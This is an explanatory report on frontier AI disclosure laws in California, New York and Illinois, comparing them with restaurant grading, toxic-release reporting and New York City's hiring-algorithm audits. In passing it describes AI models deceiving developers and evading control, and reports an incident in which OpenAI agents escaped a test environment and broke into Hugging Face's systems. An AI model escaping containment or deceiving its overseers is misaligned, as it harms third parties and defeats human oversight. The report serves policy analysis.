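# How strongly transparency and disclosure duties constrain frontier AI developers

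## What the disclosure laws require, and of whom

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the largest AI models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious accidents to a public authority. Three American states have such laws: California since September 2025, New York since December 2025 (rewritten in March 2026) and Illinois since July 2026. They apply to a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer must write down how it checks whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, and must then follow what it wrote. None of the laws prescribes the check itself or sets a level of danger above which a developer may not release a model.

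### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried a stricter approach, passing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), companies would have needed the ability to turn off models under their direct control if something went wrong.

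Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, his letter to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by the money and computation that went into them. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He did not reject regulation as such, and conceded that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before it acts.

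Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). The same day, Newsom announced that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state work out what to do instead. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. In 2025 the group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, whose central recommendation is "trust but verify".

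The slogan responds to a dilemma. If a legislature writes detailed rules now, it may lock in useless ones, because AI changes so fast, but if it waits, serious harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how disclosure is supposed to help. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules later. Cuéllar is one of the co-authors, so this is partly the designers' own account of their design. The account implies that a disclosure law succeeds if it produces information that someone can check and act on.

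Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly one year after the veto. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar gave it a measured endorsement, writing in a statement that it "moves us towards" the principles of their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The Act provides for trust more fully than for verification, since it does not require an outside audit.

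SB 53 still uses computation to decide which developers it covers, the feature Newsom had criticised. The legislature answered him mostly by attaching lighter duties to the threshold and by telling the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. In the text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It objected that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. So by its own account, California was making an existing practice mandatory and trying to make its quality more consistent.

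Industry received this bill better than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and its co-founder Jack Clark, in remarks quoted by The Hill, praised it for setting "meaningful transparency requirements" without "prescriptive technical mandates". Some observers outside the industry also defend this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

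### New York and Illinois

New York went through much the same exchange in a few months. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum attached, but she had by then agreed with legislators to rewrite it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and legislators bargained some stronger measures back in.

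Hochul signed the rewritten Act on 27 March 2026. It no longer includes the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, the audit requirement, or a section protecting employees who report safety concerns, as the law firm Cooley shows in its comparison of the versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Other parts of the Act are stricter than California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with the state and pay towards the cost of supervising them. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write further rules.

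Illinois used the same template but restored the audit. The legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk SLG, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. National Law Review reported that both AI safety advocates and industry supported it. Such broad support could mean either that the bill was well made or that it required little of the companies.

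### Which models and which firms

The three laws define their terms in nearly the same words, so this section uses California's text. A *foundation model* is a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its main training run ends, so Cooley advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

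A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computation to make it one, so a developer can qualify before it has a product. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates count, a frontier developer with little revenue of its own is large if its corporate group's revenue exceeds that threshold.

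Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both name OpenAI and Anthropic as firms that must register in New York. National Law Review estimates that the Illinois law covers "only a handful" of developers. Google, Meta and xAI are likely candidates too, since each builds very large general-purpose models and belongs to a group with revenue far above the threshold. This is an inference, because developers seldom publish how much computation a model took, and outsiders have to estimate it. California's legislature evidently recognized this difficulty, because it told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. New York's Act requires the new office to publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which will help outsiders identify them.

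*Catastrophic risk* is the term on which most of the duties hang, and its definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these kinds of conduct:

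- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from a model repeating information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

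This definition leaves out several kinds of harm. If a criminal closely directs a model through a billion-dollar attack on a bank, the clause on cyberattacks does not apply because a human oversaw the attack, and the loss probably falls outside the Act altogether unless the model also escaped someone's control. The definition also excludes harms that build up across many small incidents, and the deepfakes and disinformation that Newsom mentioned in his veto letter. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 without disclosing anything about any of these harms.

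### The duties and their dates

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It also prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The remaining disclosure duties fall only on large frontier developers, and the most important of them is the framework.

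A *frontier AI framework* is the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds at which the developer judges a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). The developer describes its own approach to each subject, and the Act then requires it to comply with the framework. In California, the state can penalise each violation by up to $1 million.

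Every *transparency report* must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a *system card*, the technical document that many of them already publish with a model.

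A *critical safety incident* is any of four kinds of event. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth, which does not require harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

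Large developers also use their models internally, sometimes well before release, and the public cannot see this use. SB 53 requires them to send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use.

The table lists each duty with its start date. The New York dates and terms come from the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois ones come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

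| Duty | Who owes it | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, comply with it, review it yearly | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027; must describe "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 on the Act's text; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
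| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | From 1 January 2026; within 15 days | From 1 January 2027; within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 on the Act's text; within 72 hours |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2026; every three months, or on a reasonable schedule of the developer's own | From 1 January 2027; every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | From 1 January 2027 on the Act's text; every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
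| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | None | None | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later |
| Register with the state and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | None | From 1 January 2027; renew every two years | From 1 January 2027; renew yearly |

In all three states, developers have a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

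Published summaries disagree about when the Illinois duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents begin. National Law Review gives 1 January 2028, but 1 January 2027 looks right from the text of the Act. The Act takes effect on that date, and it expressly postpones the framework and the audit by a year but gives no later date for the two kinds of report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* fits this reading, with a general start in 2027 and "certain obligations" that follow in 2028. Under the earlier date, a large developer must spend a year summarising risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This problem is mostly theoretical, since California has required the same companies to keep a framework since January 2026.

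The nearest equivalent abroad is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations (a tenth of the American figure), commit to a safety framework and a report on each model. They send these documents to the Commission's AI Office, whereas the American laws rely mainly on publication.

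### Where the laws stand on 4 December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force on 4 December 2026, so any record of how developers behave under such a law comes from that state and covers eleven months. New York's RAISE Act takes effect four weeks later. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, Infobae reports. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that on 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act. No developer has yet had to file an incident report or a risk summary in New York.

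These duties may change. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that in September Hochul floated the idea that New York might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would regulate conduct, much like the shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047. The RAISE Act allows rules that implement its existing duties or add reporting or publication requirements, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need a new statute. The new office has more freedom over reporting and publication requirements, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would replace the separate state standards with a uniform national one.

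In California's next scheduled review, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would have to enact any change. Changing any of these definitions would alter which developers owe the duties, even if the duties stayed the same.

Whether these duties bind developers is a separate question from whether they protect incumbents, though arguments about the laws often confuse the two. A duty binds if it makes a developer act differently than it otherwise would have, for example by running a test it would have skipped or delaying a release. It protects incumbents, the firms already at the top, if it costs rivals and new entrants proportionally more. If the big developers were already publishing frameworks, a duty to publish one changes little for them, and whether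 it shields them depends on what it costs a newcomer. A newcomer with revenue below $500 million owes no framework, which weakens the argument that the duty entrenches incumbents but does not make it stricter for OpenAI. An annual audit, by contrast, might bind every developer it covers and still be most burdensome for the company that crossed the revenue line last year.

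## How publication could change a developer's conduct

SB 53 does not require a developer to run extra tests or hold back a model, so any change in how OpenAI or Anthropic handles a dangerous capability must come from what happens after publication or inside the company as it writes the framework. There are four plausible routes, each with several steps, and a route fails if any of its steps fails.

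### Four routes from a document to a decision

The enforcement route makes a developer's published commitments legally binding. A developer might commit, for instance, not to release a model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent until certain safeguards are in place. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so if somebody notices a breach, the attorney general can sue. A developer that foresees this keeps a promise it would rather have dropped. The step most likely to fail is the drafting, because the developer writes the commitments itself and has a reason to keep them vague if the law fines breaches but allows vague wording. The state could easily prove a breach of "we will delay release if the model scores above 50% on this test" but could hardly ever prove a breach of "we will apply appropriate safeguards".

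In the audience route, customers, investors, employees or journalists learn from the published documents that one developer tests its models less carefully than a rival. They switch supplier, sell shares, resign or write a critical article, and the developer improves its testing to win them back. The weakest step is getting readers to act. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but a bank that moves its business to a more careful AI developer gains almost no protection from an engineered pandemic, because the careless developer still serves everyone else. Employees and journalists are better placed to apply pressure, since a resignation or an article can embarrass a company even if its sales don't change.

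A duty to publish could lead a developer to create new internal processes even if nobody outside the company read the disclosures. A company cannot truthfully describe how it decides that a capability is dangerous unless it has some way of deciding. So it appoints someone to set up tests, and that person gains a say in release decisions. Congress relied on a similar mechanism in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required executives to vouch for their companies' financial controls. The mechanism fails if a company can write the description without creating the process. It also changes nothing if the process already existed, as it probably did at developers that had published voluntary frameworks. The effect should therefore be largest for newer developers and for subjects that the voluntary frameworks neglected.

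The legislative route is the slowest. Disclosures show officials what developers do, officials spot a gap, and the legislature passes a stricter rule that binds developers directly. The "trust but verify" approach relies on this route. A developer might also improve its conduct early to head off the stricter rule. The process is most likely to fail at enactment, because the companies that publish the information can also lobby against the rule. Neither SB 1047 nor the first version of the RAISE Act got past its governor intact.

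No one has measured any of these routes for frontier AI over a long enough period to say much. Other fields have had disclosure laws for decades, and researchers have studied some of them closely.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best evidence for the audience route comes from restaurant hygiene grades. On three evenings in November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their health inspection grade on a card in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting these restaurants for years, but the new rule let customers see what they had found.

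The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the change as a natural experiment. They combined the county's inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

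Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or softer inspectors. To tell these apart, Jin and Leslie turned to hospital admissions. They compared foodborne illness in Los Angeles with foodborne illness in the rest of California, and used other digestive disorders, which dirty kitchens do not cause, as a second control. In the simplest form of this design, the effect of the cards is

(change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California).

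In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using their full statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant hygiene grade cards had cut these admissions by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Ho and his co-authors had wanted to build on the result in a randomised trial in Seattle. But the result no longer held when they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

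In the years before the cards, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently traceable mostly to a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the region when grading began. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, about twice the drop in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in that period, and found a "grading effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the original model assumed foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the control areas. When they relaxed that assumption, the effect disappeared.

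Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, held to their conclusion. They found that the decline in Los Angeles stands out against central and northern California, but conceded that it is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have spilled over into neighbouring counties. Spillovers could explain part of the fall in 1998, but not why salmonella was already declining in both Los Angeles and Orange County in 1996. The critics' figures do not prove that the cards had no effect on health, either. A few outbreaks account for most hospitalisations, and in the working-paper version Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect.

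Losing the hospital result weakens the rest of the case, because Jin and Leslie needed it to rule out the possibility that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, a research project on disclosure laws, notes some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time, and reports grade inflation in San Diego. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers respond to a simple grade still stands. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study carried out with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, also found that customers respond to hygiene information. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning on the restaurants with the worst scores cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning became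 less likely to receive another.

So customers can discipline a business when the information is simple and a better restaurant is nearby. Leslie warned against generalizing this result. He told Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers, if graded, might chase the best grade even where its criteria did not suit them. A developer that knew which test readers would look at could likewise chase a high score on it, even if the test did not suit its model.

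### Toxic releases and the trouble with self-reported figures

The diners who read a restaurant's grade are also the people at risk. Pollution is a closer match for catastrophic AI risk, since much of the harm falls on people who buy nothing from the factory. In 1986, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, Congress required American industrial plants to report how much of each listed chemical they released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory.

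In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the first release of Toxics Release Inventory data, in June 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day. Reported releases of the chemicals originally listed then fell by nearly half over about a decade. Advocates of disclosure often treat this decline as their great success, because the law that created the inventory did not order any plant to emit less.

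It is hard to say how much of the fall was real. Plants nationwide began reporting at the same time, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, midway through the period. Plants could also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared reported falls in air emissions with readings from the EPA's own monitors and found that the monitors did not always show a matching fall. The leading digits of the reported figures for lead and nitric acid also did not fit the pattern typical of genuine measurements. Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), studied the rule that plants must report a chemical only if they handle more than a set quantity. A plant that drops just below the threshold can stop reporting while it continues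 to pollute. She estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

The inventory probably changed conduct somewhat, since a company that has just lost market value has a reason to examine its emissions. But the pressure was to lower the reported number, and a plant could do that without cutting its pollution by the same amount. De Marchi and Hamilton could show this only because the EPA had its own monitors.

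### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the nearest precedent for the frontier AI laws, since it governs software and relies on publication. Since July 2023, it has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell applicants about the tool. Like SB 53, which doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, the law doesn't limit how biased a tool may be.

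*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a study of whether employers complied, in which 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and counted 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

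These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or has broken it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards professional jobs because it came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies.

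The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. They usually report the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. Yet people in the auditing business told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers suggest that lawyers may think it safer not to publish a bad ratio because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court. They also cite de Marchi and Hamilton's work as a warning about false figures, though they could not tell whether anyone had misreported here.

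One reply to the researchers shows that the law led a company to stop using such tools for New York City jobs, though it uses them elsewhere. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how fairly its human recruiters choose, and the law does not require anyone to audit those recruiters.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A vendor's post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's auditors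 found at least 17. The agency received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who don't know about the software have no reason to complain.

A low detection rate weakens deterrence. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. An employer who expects the agency to catch one violation in 17 faces an expected fine of roughly $32,000 a year, even if the agency always reviews the company and always imposes the maximum. A discrimination suit could cost far more. At the same detection rate, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would mean an expected fine of about $59,000.

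After the audit, the agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the agency's whole remit. This gives the legislative route a little support, but the agency was responding to auditors who had examined its records, and the employers' own disclosures had shown almost nothing. The restaurant cards similarly began with a television report, not with the inspection results that the county already held.

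### When disclosure changes conduct

Scholars of disclosure disagree mostly about how often it works. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), analysed 18 disclosure policies and found many ineffective. They argued that a policy succeeds when the information changes what its users do, and their response changes what the discloser does. Their model case was restaurant grading, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, they drew entirely from Los Angeles. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), called the technique a "spectacular failure", mainly because most people neither understand nor use the large amounts of information companies give them.

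This second objection has less force against the frontier AI laws than against mortgage paperwork, because ordinary users aren't expected to read safety frameworks. The likely readers are regulators, journalists and researchers. With only a few developers to follow, they could read every framework in full, though the harder problems arise after they have done so.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these problems into three gaps. The paper is about laws that make developers describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, but its analysis also applies to other disclosure duties. There is a specification gap when the required information cannot serve the law's purpose. AB 2013, for example, makes a developer disclose whether its data include copyrighted work, but a novelist wants to know whether they include her novel. There is an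 enforcement gap when nobody checks the disclosures. American food labels have a standard format, yet when the Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random checks, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. There is an impact gap when accurate information leads to no change, for instance because every supplier behaves the same way and customers have no better alternative.

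Together with the three cases, this suggests four conditions for disclosure to change conduct. Readers need a measure they can compare across companies. At least one reader must be able to act on it in a way that affects the company. Someone must be able to detect false or missing statements, and the company must lose more from them than it gains.

| Condition | Los Angeles grade cards | Toxics Release Inventory | Local Law 144 | Frontier AI laws |
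|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable measure | One letter on a common scale | Quantity of each chemical, plant by plant | Impact ratios for each group | None; each developer chooses its tests and thresholds |
| A reader who can act | Diners | Investors, neighbours, press | Applicants, who rarely find the audits | Officials, staff, press; customers have little reason to |
| Detection of falsehood | Inspectors set the grade | A few air monitors; plants estimate their own releases | Mostly complaints, of which there were two | Little outside access to models and records |
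| Cost of falsehood | Hardly arises, since inspectors issue the card | Federal fines | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

Frontier AI lacks a safety measure that readers can compare across developers. Two developers can both report that a model stayed below their threshold for help with biological weapons and mean different things, because each chose its own threshold and test. Readers can compare how much each developer wrote, but that is a poor guide to safety. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" should produce longer documents, but it does not create a common scale. The lack of a common scale most weakens publication's effect through its audience. It also weakens the effect through legislation, because officials who cannot rank developers will struggle to say what a good one does.

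Frontier AI also lacks a reliable way to catch a false statement. The developer holds the model, the test results and the internal messages. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. That accident had already made headlines, and a misstatement about a badly run test would attract far less scrutiny. Food companies sometimes sue competitors over false labels, and rival AI developers have the expertise to doubt one another's claims, but SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney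 general.

The laws also recreate some of New York City's null compliance, this time in incident reporting. Outsiders can mostly work out who must publish a framework, but they cannot tell why a developer has not reported an incident. There may have been none, or the company may have decided that an event fell outside the definition.

Frontier AI partly meets the condition that some readers can act on what a developer publishes. An attorney general can sue, and engineers with scarce skills can leave for a competitor. Customers are less able to act, for the reason given earlier. A candid risk assessment could also become evidence against the developer after an accident, just as a bad audit could for an employer. A developer can protect itself with warnings so broad that they are never false. Similarly, American food labels began to declare sesame more often after disclosure became compulsory,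 since a company risks little by over-reporting an allergen.

The new laws come closest to meeting the condition that false statements carry a penalty. SB 53 penalizes false statements and names an enforcer, whereas AB 2013 names no agency. But a fine deters only in proportion to the chance of detection, so the enforcement route depends on someone outside the company being able to check its statements. The process route needs no outside reader. A company that sets up a testing team to write its framework may end up with better tests even if no one could have caught it lying, though outsiders would then find it hard to know that the law caused the improvement.

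## The duty to write a safety framework and follow it

The duty to write and follow a safety framework looks like the SB 53 duty most likely to bind a large developer, because a company that breaks its own published rules also breaks the law, although the company writes those rules itself. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. For companies that already published such documents voluntarily, the Act added a legal duty to implement and comply with them.

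### What a framework must cover

The Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten listed subjects, which is a weak requirement. A company that consults outside assessors only when its managers see a need can satisfy the Act by describing that as its approach.

Legislators knew when they voted on California's SB 53 that its requirements were light. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and describes it as simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and made companies publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. Legislators removed both provisions to answer opponents' objections.

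OpenAI published its twenty-page *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designates it as its framework under SB 53. The document is a good example of what a covered company writes. The table lists the Act's ten subjects alongside OpenAI's treatment of them.

| Subject in the Act | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, inform its approach |
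| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control; it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" |
| Mitigations that follow from the assessments | "Appropriate" measures, tailored to the model's capability; no list of measures for each tier |
| Review of risks and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards |
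| Use of outside assessors | It "may" seek input from outside experts |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report | It reassesses the framework at least every 12 months; an updated model may prompt lighter tests |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, detailed logging |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A summary of a separate response plan |
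| Internal governance | It names the responsible company within the group and refers to another policy for detail |
| Risk from internal use | It covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight |

An outsider with access to OpenAI's systems could check the entry on weights by seeing whether the weights are encrypted. OpenAI commits to very little in the entries on mitigations and outside assessors. Its clearest promises about the framework itself are deadlines, which mostly repeat the Act.

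### Review, amendment and redaction

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", and no official has to approve the change or the reasons for it.

A company could therefore lower a safeguard on Monday, release a model under the weaker rule on Tuesday and explain the change the following month. The Act leaves open whether this is lawful. The release breaks the framework if "framework" means the text on the company's website, but complies if it means the company's current documented protocol, published or not. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which favours the company, but the attorney general could argue that publication is part of the duty.

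Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years, so a court could examine it later. But journalists and watchdogs cannot tell when a company has broken a rule it redacted, and section 22757.12 does not require the company to send the state an unredacted copy.

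### How a company's own words become enforceable

Section 22757.15 makes the framework legally binding. Under the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer owes a civil penalty for four violations: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can sue.

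Under SB 53, the attorney general compares OpenAI's conduct with the safety framework that OpenAI wrote. Most other safety laws contain the standard they enforce, as regulations on machine guards do. American privacy law is similar to SB 53 in that the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice. SB 53 goes further in one respect, because the attorney general does not have to show that the broken promise could have misled anyone.

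The state does not have to show harm, and good faith does not excuse a breach of the framework. The Act exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but only from its ban on false statements. On a plain reading, a developer that honestly misreads its own framework and breaks it as a result has still violated the Act, though the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

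The words "compliant document" may also let the attorney general challenge empty frameworks. A company that promises only "appropriate measures" has arguably not described *how* it approaches mitigation, so its framework may not comply with the Act. This argument would be easier to win in New York, where the framework must describe these matters "in detail". It is untested in California, where a court might well decide that the legislature, having chosen to prescribe no standards, did not mean to impose one through the word "how".

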